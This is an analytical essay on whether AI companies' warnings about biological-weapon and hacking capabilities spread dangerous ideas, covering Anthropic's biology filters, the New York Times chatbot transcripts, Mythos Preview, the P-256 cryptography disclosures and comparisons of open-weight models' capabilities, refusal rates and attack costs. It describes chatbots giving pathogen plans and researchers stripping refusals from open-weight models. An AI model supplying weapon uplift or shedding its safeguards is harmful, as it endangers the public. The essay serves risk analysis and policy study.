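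Anthropic made its firmest statement in August, in a post about a product update. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it had blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a better filter had cut these interruptions by about 85% in the company's tests. It said Anthropic had imposed them because its assessments showed that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, including abilities the person could not find anywhere else. The only remaining hedge was the word "could", but a month later, in the technical document for the next version, Anthropic again admitted that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. The product post therefore gave a simpler picture than the company's own testers did.

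The post also shows why silence would be difficult. Doctors, students and drug researchers had paid for a model that refused to discuss much of their work, and Anthropic owed them a reason. Even without an explanation, anyone who asked about biology and got a different model could have guessed that the company saw a danger there. A developer that restricts a subject can leave out the details, but it can't easily hide the restriction or its purpose.

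### The New York Times transcripts

On 30 April 2026 The New York Times published a long investigation, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which newspapers elsewhere reprinted. Scientists had given the paper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots answered questions about making and using biological weapons. The article is a useful comparison with the company statements because the reporters and their sources openly worried about helping an attacker.

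The article opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release. The chatbot gave him a plan for altering a pathogen and releasing it in public. Relman asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or print certain other details because he feared they might prompt someone to attempt an attack. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some of his conversations but withheld others he thought too dangerous.

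The paper withheld the details that would have been most useful in a laboratory, but it matched particular kinds of answer to named products, outlined one delivery method, and mentioned a comparison of how well leading models refuse dangerous biology questions. Someone who already wanted to use AI could learn more from these passages than from a typical threshold announcement. The companies had mostly described danger in terms of levels and thresholds, while the article described scenes, which are easier to remember.

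Esvelt and other scientists told the paper they worried that news coverage could provide a "road map for bad actors", but they took part because they hoped public scrutiny would make the companies improve their products. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix a problem unless experts warn them about it. That is a good reason to tell the companies, but it doesn't by itself justify telling everyone else.

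The case for publicity depends on private warnings not working well enough, and the article has some evidence that they don't. Relman's client added safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted its filters over one agricultural threat, but the reporters could still get worrying answers about it another way. Esvelt evidently still thought the problem needed attention three years after he helped prepare a demonstration for a White House meeting in 2023. A colleague came to that meeting with a box of unassembled biological materials that a chatbot had helped him choose.

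OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Three months later, in an August post, Anthropic described a newer model as capable of significant uplift. Both claims can be true, because Sanderford was talking about answers that had passed through the safeguards of models then on sale, while the post was about abilities that the newer model's safeguards were meant to contain.

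Seven experts in virology and biosecurity read the transcripts for the paper, and those it quoted reacted differently. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies creative and realistic. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it, but he worried about experienced people using AI. The article also reported that most experts still consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, but its headline, like those about the companies' announcements, left that out.

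On the day the story appeared, a University of Virginia newsletter, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), predicted that it would circulate and said that it should. The story was still getting attention in August, when the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research group that studies how terrorists use technology, published *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* by Alexe (2026). The article opens with the newspaper's findings and examines what they mean for terrorism. Counter-terrorism specialists need this kind of article, but it also publicizes the original claims again.

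### Who says the warnings give attackers the idea?

Named critics who make this accusation outright against AI companies are hard to find. Relman and Esvelt come close, but they were concerned about news coverage and about details they themselves held. Leitenberg made the accusation forcefully in 2005, but against government officials. People in biosecurity teach the same point as a general lesson, usually with the Zawahiri letter as the example.

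The gap may exist because a critic who makes this accusation has to believe both that AI could help an attacker and that talking about it is a mistake. People who believe AI could help an attacker tend to want the public and the government to act, which takes publicity. Those who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to fear that warnings will inspire an attacker. Some critics may also keep quiet because a public complaint would draw more attention to the idea.

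The most careful discussion of the problem comes from work on faked audio, images and video. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered how machine learning researchers could avoid helping criminals. They use "attention hazard" broadly, to include alerting people who had not realised that a technology could serve their aims, which is partly an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. One remedy they discuss is to be very careful about describing malicious uses to journalists and others with a large audience.

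They also give the best reply to the accusation, which is that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. If researchers never mention that criminals could clone voices, fewer criminals may think of it, but technology platforms will feel little pressure to build detectors and phone companies will have less reason to stop callers from faking their numbers. Some public concern may be needed to get the defences built. Someone who objects to warnings about biological weapons should therefore also say what else would prompt DNA suppliers and governments to act.

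The United States has made disappointing progress in turning the warnings into defences. President Biden's order of October 2023, issued during the first wave of concern, required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. According to Transformer, President Trump rescinded the order before the rule took effect. His replacement would have covered other researchers too, but the deadline for writing the new framework passed without one. In early 2026 two senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, and in June the AI companies were still asking for such a requirement.

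The New York Times reported that federal budget requests for biodefence also fell by nearly half in 2025, and that several senior biosecurity experts left the government without being replaced. A White House official told the paper that the administration was committed to keeping Americans safe, and another told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration had been developing policy on AI and biology for more than a year. Warnings may still have helped in other ways, for instance by making it easier for safety staff inside companies to get resources. But anyone defending the publicity on Ovadya and Whittlestone's grounds has to explain why three years of warnings have not led to compulsory screening.

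The companies have tried to connect their warnings to practical work. OpenAI paired its June 2025 post with a biodefence meeting for government researchers and nonprofits, and argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before choosing safeguards. It withheld details that could help people defeat those safeguards. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented the company's concerns as part of an action plan for using AI to strengthen defences. The risk of issuing a warning is much easier to justify when the warning gives defenders something to do than when it only announces that the danger has grown.

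### Exaggeration and marketing

A more common complaint is that the warnings overstate the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Matsakis that people expect new technologies to develop smoothly and forget the difficulties their users face. Each stage of making a biological weapon needs different specialists with practical experience, and she did not think a model could replace that experience.

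In the subtitle of *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni accuses the people issuing the warnings of loving the sound of their own doomsaying. He accepts that an unrestricted model could help with some of the work of making a biological weapon, but complains that alarming articles leave out the hardest parts. He also asks which existing terrorist groups have ambitions to make one, and why an angry loner wouldn't just buy a rifle.

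Experiments partly support the sceptics, at least on laboratory work. In a trial described by Transformer, the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks using either a leading model from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, the models made no significant difference, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. For written plans, newer evidence suggests that AI does help. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot, but its own 2025 trials found a large one.

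Models have improved a great deal since both trials, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks. Sceptics who rely on results from 2025 are therefore judging models that the companies have already replaced. But the early critics had a point about timing, since Amodei testified before there was good evidence that models helped at all. His testimony may have been a good forecast, but the public had no easy way to tell that it was not yet a finding.

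The companies deny that they are trying to frighten people. Anthropic's position in its September 2025 post is much more modest than most headlines suggest. The company wrote that its aim was "not alarmism", described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and acknowledged that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is.

The suspicion that the warnings are a kind of advertising is common, although it is harder to find a named critic who has said this about the biology announcements in particular. The reasoning is that a model capable enough to help make a biological weapon must also be capable enough for ordinary business tasks such as accounting. The warnings can also help the companies in subtler ways. Matsakis observed in 2023 that people kept citing bioweapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI, which competes with the closed models that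 OpenAI and Anthropic sell. In the same interviews in which OpenAI warned Axios about biology, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the models' growing abilities showed why the United States should lead the world's AI infrastructure. The 2026 letter asked Congress for new rules on companies that sell DNA rather than on AI companies.

However, Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that the biology block would frustrate legitimate users, and kept much of it after the August update, so professional drug researchers still could not use the model for much of their work. A company that only wanted to look impressive could have issued the warning without the block. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested in TIME that AI companies probably act from both genuine concern and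 fear of legal liability. That seems more plausible than a pure publicity stunt, though the companies may also welcome the publicity.

Even an exaggerated warning from a chief executive can persuade people to try AI for a biological attack, because a chief executive ought to know what the technology can do. Calling the warning hype therefore doesn't answer the charge that it inspires people. But if the warning is exaggerated, those people may waste their effort, as al-Qaeda may have done in Kandahar. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that malicious people who take up a new technology may give it up if they think it isn't working.

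This is only partly reassuring, because someone who fails to make a weapon can still hurt people along the way, and a beginner may struggle to recognise the failure if a chatbot keeps giving confident advice. A warning also keeps circulating as the technology improves. If the 2023 speeches persuaded anyone that AI could help with a biological attack, that person was probably wrong about the models of 2023, but could have returned to the idea three years later with much better tools.

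### Neglect of more common threats

Hersman and Nelson made a different objection in their TIME article. They welcomed the companies' attention to pandemics but argued that everyone concerned was "overly focused" on the lone terrorist who makes a virus. Attacks by states and organised groups get much less study, as do explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Each of these weapons involves different technical steps and so needs its own safety tests. They are unlikely to kill millions but could still kill many people.

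Nelson told The New York Times that the models' safeguards were like "a flimsy wooden fence", so she isn't calling the warnings false. She wants more protection, spread over more kinds of attack. Mauroni, who read the same TIME article, would spend less on the remote chance of an AI-assisted attack and more on ordinary laboratory security and natural pandemics, which he considers much more probable. Transformer reported a similar view from David Manheim, who takes AI risk seriously and founded a nonprofit working on resilience to large-scale risks. He said that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

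The companies say they concentrate on viruses because the damage could spread far beyond the first victims. Kaplan told TIME that most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, while COVID had killed millions. Anthropic deliberately did not try to block every weapon that could cause deaths, because broader filters would also hinder legitimate users. This is a defensible way for a company to allocate its effort, but a poor guide for a government, which also has to deal with attacks that kill ten or a hundred people. The emphasis on viruses also means that the companies do little testing in the areas where an ordinary attacker is most likely to succeed.

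### Does one more announcement add anything?

By late 2026 the idea that AI could help with biological weapons was widely known. A US vice president had spoken about it, and in 2025 President Trump had told leaders at the United Nations that he wanted to prevent biological disasters and thought AI could help. The heads of four AI companies had written to Congress. In August, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) mentioned in passing that the largest AI companies had highlighted the risk themselves, treating this as something its readers would already know. In September, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported Anthropic's statement that it had stopped possible attempts to make such weapons.

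People with violent aims can also think of asking a chatbot without having seen a company's warning. Indian police arrested a doctor over a ricin plot in 2025, and an investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. Nothing in that account suggests that he had read a company's announcement. Millions of people ask chatbots for help with whatever they are working on, and some of them will be planning crimes.

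Another routine announcement is therefore unlikely to introduce many people to the idea. If a developer places its next model in the same category as the last three, a potential attacker learns almost nothing new from the label. The first warnings, which nobody can now withdraw, created most of the idea hazard.

But even after wide publicity, some potential attackers may not have heard the idea or taken it seriously. A commenter under Mauroni's post, who was helping to write an article on screening systems, doubted that loners who want to do harm would even think of this route. If the commenter is right, the people who haven't yet considered it are few, but they are the ones more publicity could influence. New people also become violent every year, including some who were children when Amodei first spoke to Congress. A new headline can reach them when they are thinking about violence, even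 if the rest of the public has lost interest in the subject.

An announcement can also change how believable the idea is. In 2024 OpenAI said that its model did not enable non-experts to make biological weapons. In 2025 the companies said they could not rule out that their models might help novices, and in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere. Someone who had dismissed the early speeches as hype would have had a better reason to believe the later warning, and so would a health official deciding whether to prepare.

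## When an announcement proves that a cyberattack is possible

Claims about hacking are much easier to check than Anthropic's August claim about biology, which readers had no practical way to test. If a company announces that its model can break into a popular program, a rival with a similar model can try the same thing that day, without a laboratory or dangerous materials. State hacking units and competing AI companies, which could make the most use of such news, had the idea long ago, so the idea hazard is small for them. But they may still doubt that a large effort would be worthwhile, and an announcement can remove that doubt.

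### The value of knowing that something works

A government codebreaking team deciding whether to attack a cipher doesn't know whether the cipher has a weakness anyone can find, let alone where it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search would cost $10 million and success would be worth $100 million. If the team puts its chances at 5%, the expected return is $5 million, which is less than the search would cost. If another team then announces that it has found a weakness, the codebreakers might raise their estimate to 50%, for an expected return of $50 million, even though they have learned nothing about the method.

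Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues gave an early warning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that the results of testing AI models might demonstrate new offensive technologies, and that publishing them could spur investment in weapons programmes, hacking and the digital oppression of citizens. They compared this with the 1940s, when, on one view, the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, still favoured both testing models and reporting the results to outsiders.

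The history of the atomic bomb only partly supports the comparison. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had its own programme and spies inside the American one, so Stalin already knew that such a weapon might work. But two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee to speed up the work, so proof apparently mattered even to a government that already had the idea and some of the details. Secrecy had also given the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

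Shevlane and colleagues also worried about rival AI companies. Dangerous abilities often rise with general ability, so a company that reads a competitor's results may learn that it is falling behind and neglect safety to catch up. They suggested that developers could tell each other when a model passes certain thresholds, set high to avoid revealing details, and wait until release to share more. This would hide how good the model is, but rivals would still learn that a model can reach the threshold.

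### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, restates Anthropic's launch claim that the model could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, including several major libraries of encryption code.

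The restriction kept the tool from attackers, but the announcement still gave anyone running a rival laboratory or a state hacking unit reason to believe that a language model could do this. The value of that news depends on how surprising it was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, or turn them into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of trend. It found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering flaws.

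On that estimate, a rival who followed the trend would have expected models this good at exploitation around November 2026. Such a rival learned of them several months early from the announcement, which is useful but hardly comparable to learning the secret of the atomic bomb. Epoch AI's finding also counts against the argument that the model mainly helps defenders. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, whereas attackers can do plenty of damage with known flaws that many people haven't patched.

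Governments and rival companies took several steps in the following months, but it is hard to tell how many were responses to the April announcement. In June the Trump administration called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare covered both steps in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By August OpenAI was warning that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had been improving its models for years, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's announcement made it work faster.

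Anthropic's own restriction was short-lived. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. A rival who learned in April that such a model was possible could study a version with safeguards about two months later.

The July post gave rivals another kind of help. It described how Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could publish the details because neither attack affected any system in use. It also reported that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. That may be the most valuable figure in the post to a rival, because it suggests that such work is affordable as well as possible. The post also helped defenders. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com,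 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

### A warning that named no algorithm

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same problem with cryptography that was already in use. On 5 December they jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

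It made sense to withhold the dates, because a rival could learn from a timeline roughly how long the search took, as it could from the 60 hours given for HAWK. But the statement still revealed that two companies had succeeded separately, which makes it less likely that either was lucky and more likely that a third team with similar models would succeed. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a change takes a lot of work, so a sceptical rival had a reason to believe them.

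The companies defended this kind of research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, the danger would have arisen without the announcement, but the announcement can still make it arrive sooner. That matters only if adversaries repeat the discovery before defenders replace the weak systems.

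### What outsiders worked out

People had started guessing long before the statement. In October OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, noticed that none of them reported a breakthrough in cryptography and suspected that someone had intervened behind the scenes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also found the absence puzzling, and had heard from sources that AI companies were quietly checking whether their internal models could break important ciphers. A blockchain engineer drew a comparison with wartime physics at the time, and the inference is much the same as the one Flyorov made in 1942.

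Yehuda Lindell, who leads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to make such claims without evidence. *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* (Hu, 2026) reported the whole story, including Lindell's objection, in China's Science and Technology Daily seven weeks before any official warning. A foreign codebreaking agency could therefore have learned from a newspaper that American companies might be hiding something.

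Anthropic's publishing habits were another clue. It had published the HAWK attack in full, and on 30 November it released theoretical papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. If a company publishes its harmless results in full, readers can reasonably guess that a result it withholds is more serious.

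On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), by int08h, reproduces a passage that includes Chen's list of sensitive research areas. Chen meant the instruction to prevent dangerous discoveries, but the leak made things worse by showing outsiders where OpenAI thought such discoveries might lie.

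The most detailed clues came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government secrets. On 2 December it urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. It didn't name the affected algorithms, but it listed older ones for operators to look for in their systems. Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared this list with the algorithms that the agency still accepted. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that some widely used elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much of the web's security, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

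Valsorda also guessed that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the agency reported no great advance in quantum ones. US agencies had separately described the threat as not "immediate and widespread", and he thought this could mean that an attack was barely practical and that few organisations could afford it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, noted in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA still accepted RSA, an older system. He took this as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that RSA probably depends on.

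Other specialists thought that people were reading too much into the list. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the agency had recommended the same alternatives in earlier guidance, so they would probably have appeared with or without a new attack. The cryptographer Adam Back made a similar point about P-256, the curve at the centre of the speculation, which the agency had left off its approved list since 2015. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reported that Back dismissed the theories as "Chinese whispers".

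Then the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers use that word for any system weaker than its designers intended. Google announced that from 15 March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on websites that depend on certificate authorities using P-256. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also began moving away from the curve. Its cryptographers had no inside information but assumed that there had been "a substantial advance" against at least one widely deployed system. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes their view that this could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets from well-funded states.

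The bloggers and probably the browser makers were relying on the same NSA document, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. Valsorda may still be wrong about which algorithms are affected. But even a likely place to search is useful to an adversary, and the public discussion supplied one without revealing anything about how an attack works.

It would have been difficult to warn defenders without revealing this. An operator can't replace a weak algorithm without knowing which one to replace, and adversaries can read the same instructions. There are also too many affected certificates to replace in secret. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes figures showing that just over half of the hundreds of millions of web certificates issued in November contained a key based on P-256.

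Even so, this warning drew a faster response than the warnings about biological weapons. One day after the NSA advisory, Google set its deadline, and eight large technology companies publicly backed the move to post-quantum encryption. They had standards ready to adopt, and people had been preparing for the change for years.

### Confusion in the press and markets

The vague wording also caused alarm. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat", while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They can both be true if an attack would be serious but very expensive, though neither included this explanation.

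That evening, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed in a post that Cloudflare had received a briefing. He called the news "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice went well beyond that of the NSA, which still accepted RSA and some of the curves. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack also complained about "breathless" newspaper stories, including a Wall Street Journal article with "Bitcoin Doomsday" in its headline.

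Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves to prove that a payment comes from the owner. Its price had fallen to a two-year low by the next morning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA' after NSA encryption guidance*. Other cryptocurrencies also fell, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. These price changes show that investors took the warning seriously, but traders were also reacting to rumours and to each other, so prices are a poor guide to how weak the cryptography is.

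British officials were calmer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The joint statement on 5 December was partly an attempt to restore calm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe it as part of a coordinated effort with the US government and say that a US official assured them that people didn't need to hoard food. Bitcoin rose by about 3% after the statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

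By then the authorities had publicly confirmed that the discovery existed and that it concerned algorithms in use. An adversary who had dismissed Drake in October as a worried cryptocurrency researcher had much better reason to pay attention in December.

### Did publicity cause the attacks of autumn 2026?

AI-assisted attacks increased in 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator was notified of 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. The article adds that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

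The December warnings about cryptography came too late to have caused any of this. The Mythos Preview announcement came early enough, but the NCSC dates the rise to five months later. If news of the model had sent criminals rushing to try AI, some increase in late spring would have been more likely. Criminals may have needed the summer to build their tools, but the delay still makes publicity a less convincing explanation.

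The NCSC's description of the attacks points more towards cheaper access. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If so, the open-weight models attackers could download in September were roughly as good as the best closed models of February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers using those open-weight models probably didn't have the ability Anthropic had advertised. Those who bought resold access may have had more capable models.

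Better models must have helped too, because a cheap model is only useful to an attacker if it can do the work. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This looks more like familiar crime done with less labour than like people copying a spectacular new capability, and it could have happened even if no company had published a hacking score.

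Publicity may still have persuaded some criminals to look for these tools, or encouraged resellers to offer them. The available figures don't show whether this happened. Companies make their most dramatic announcements when their models have improved the most, so comparing dates can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of better models. Criminals' messages from April and May would help, as would records of when and why they first tried AI tools.

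The Japanese figures count reports, and many companies can each file one after a single breach at a shared supplier. Nobody has published how many of the 830 involved AI. Warnings can also affect the count directly, since an investigator who has read about AI hacking is more likely to look for signs of it, and a nervous company may report a breach it would once have dismissed.

These counts are also a poor test of whether published results spur investment in weapons programmes and hacking, one of the hazards that Shevlane and colleagues listed. A foreign agency that spent more on codebreaking after the December warnings would not appear in any count of breaches. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, and a government that decrypted the messages would have good reason to keep that secret.

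## How published test results rank models, and why open weights matter most

The attackers that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 had chosen cheap open-weight models or resold access to closed ones. Published test results could help someone make a similar choice, because developers, governments and charities now compare models by name, and most of these comparisons are free to read.

### What an attacker would want to know

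Someone choosing a model for an attack would care about how capable it is, how willing it is to help, what it costs to run, and who could watch or stop their use of it. Most publications cover only one or two of these. System cards mainly cover capability, while studies of refusals cover willingness. Developers openly advertise which models people can download.

Willingness is the easiest to check without help, because anyone can type a request and see whether the model refuses. Capability is much harder for a beginner to judge, since a wrong laboratory protocol can look as convincing as a correct one, so a published score gives the beginner an expert's assessment. Published refusal rates can also help an attacker, even though willingness is easy to test. Testing a closed model leaves a record with a company that may be watching for that kind of request, and a table of refusal rates would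 let the attacker skip the test.

Testers have also started to publish costs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared several models on a long simulated hacking task. At advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, though the cheapest model also got less far. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives the cost of producing one kind of working attack with a particular open-weight model. A criminal can compare that cost with what an attack might earn, which is hard to do with a benchmark percentage. A software company can use the same figure to decide how urgently to act.

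### Why the same score can mean different things

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

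Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access.

The press turned this into a ranking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the institutes hadn't named. That is a fair account of capability, but it would be a poor guide for an attacker, because the institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. A careless attacker who chose a model by capability alone could therefore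 end up using the products most likely to catch them, where they might run into filters and monitoring and could lose their account.

Kimi K3's score much more closely reflected the model people would soon be able to download. A test like this may even understate what a determined user could do with an open-weight model, because that person can keep trying, train the model further and ignore anyone who objects.

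Refusal rates, by contrast, can understate the risk of misuse. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI reported the open-weight model's capabilities and safeguards separately. It tested the safeguards only with prompts, and warned that the results were a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since users who host it themselves can remove its refusals.

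An open-weight model's refusal rate is still relevant to people who use it through an ordinary app and would never alter it. They may include many who would ask for help with violence on impulse. The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than most individuals own, so people often use them through hosting companies, which can monitor customers and cut them off. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, and the developer can't make every host apply the same rules.

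### OpenAI's comparison with rival open-weight models

OpenAI faced this problem when it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company estimated the harm that attackers could do with the model. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. To imitate this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained versions of it to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

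The extra training helped with biology but made little difference to hacking. Overall, the altered versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its High level. On simulated networks, every model tested failed completely without hints from the researchers.

OpenAI also wanted to know what releasing gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download, so Wallace and colleagues compared it on biology tests with named open-weight models from other developers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability of open-weight models but would not significantly advance it, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead.

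To show that a release adds little to what other models can already do, a developer has to measure its competitors, so the safety case includes charts that compare named, downloadable models on tests related to biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper would help attackers and decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the danger because they gave only high-level details. But that passage is about their training method, not the charts.

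The charts would probably have helped an attacker less than it seems. The researchers gave the extra training only to their own model, so they underestimated how dangerous its rivals could become with the same training. Some differences between models were within the margin of error, so an attacker who picked the top scorer might have been relying on chance. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. Wallace and colleagues add that models may differ in how easy they are to alter and how often they invent facts.

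Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness in judging each release by what it adds. If every developer shows that its model is only slightly better than the last one, a series of releases could reach the High or Critical level without any single large step. They recommend also considering each model's absolute danger. Published comparisons make it easier for developers to justify these releases, but outsiders also need the comparisons to notice the cumulative increase.

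### Remarks about competitors

Executives sometimes make these comparisons without publishing any results. In early 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that people couldn't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said the Chinese company DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks against producing it. He added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

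An attacker who heard both remarks would have learned from the first that a free, downloadable model would answer, and from the second that its answers weren't yet good enough to matter much. The first remark is easier to remember and repeat. That June, a witness told a House committee in written answers that DeepSeek's R1 "rarely refused" questions about dangerous national security issues (U.S. Congress, 2025). In the same answer, the witness mentioned that R1 lagged behind American models on scientific understanding.

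In the interview, Amodei named the model but gave no scores or description of the method. An attacker can act on a bare verdict, but a regulator or a company considering the model needs to know how Anthropic tested it, so in that respect the casual remark was worse than a careful report.

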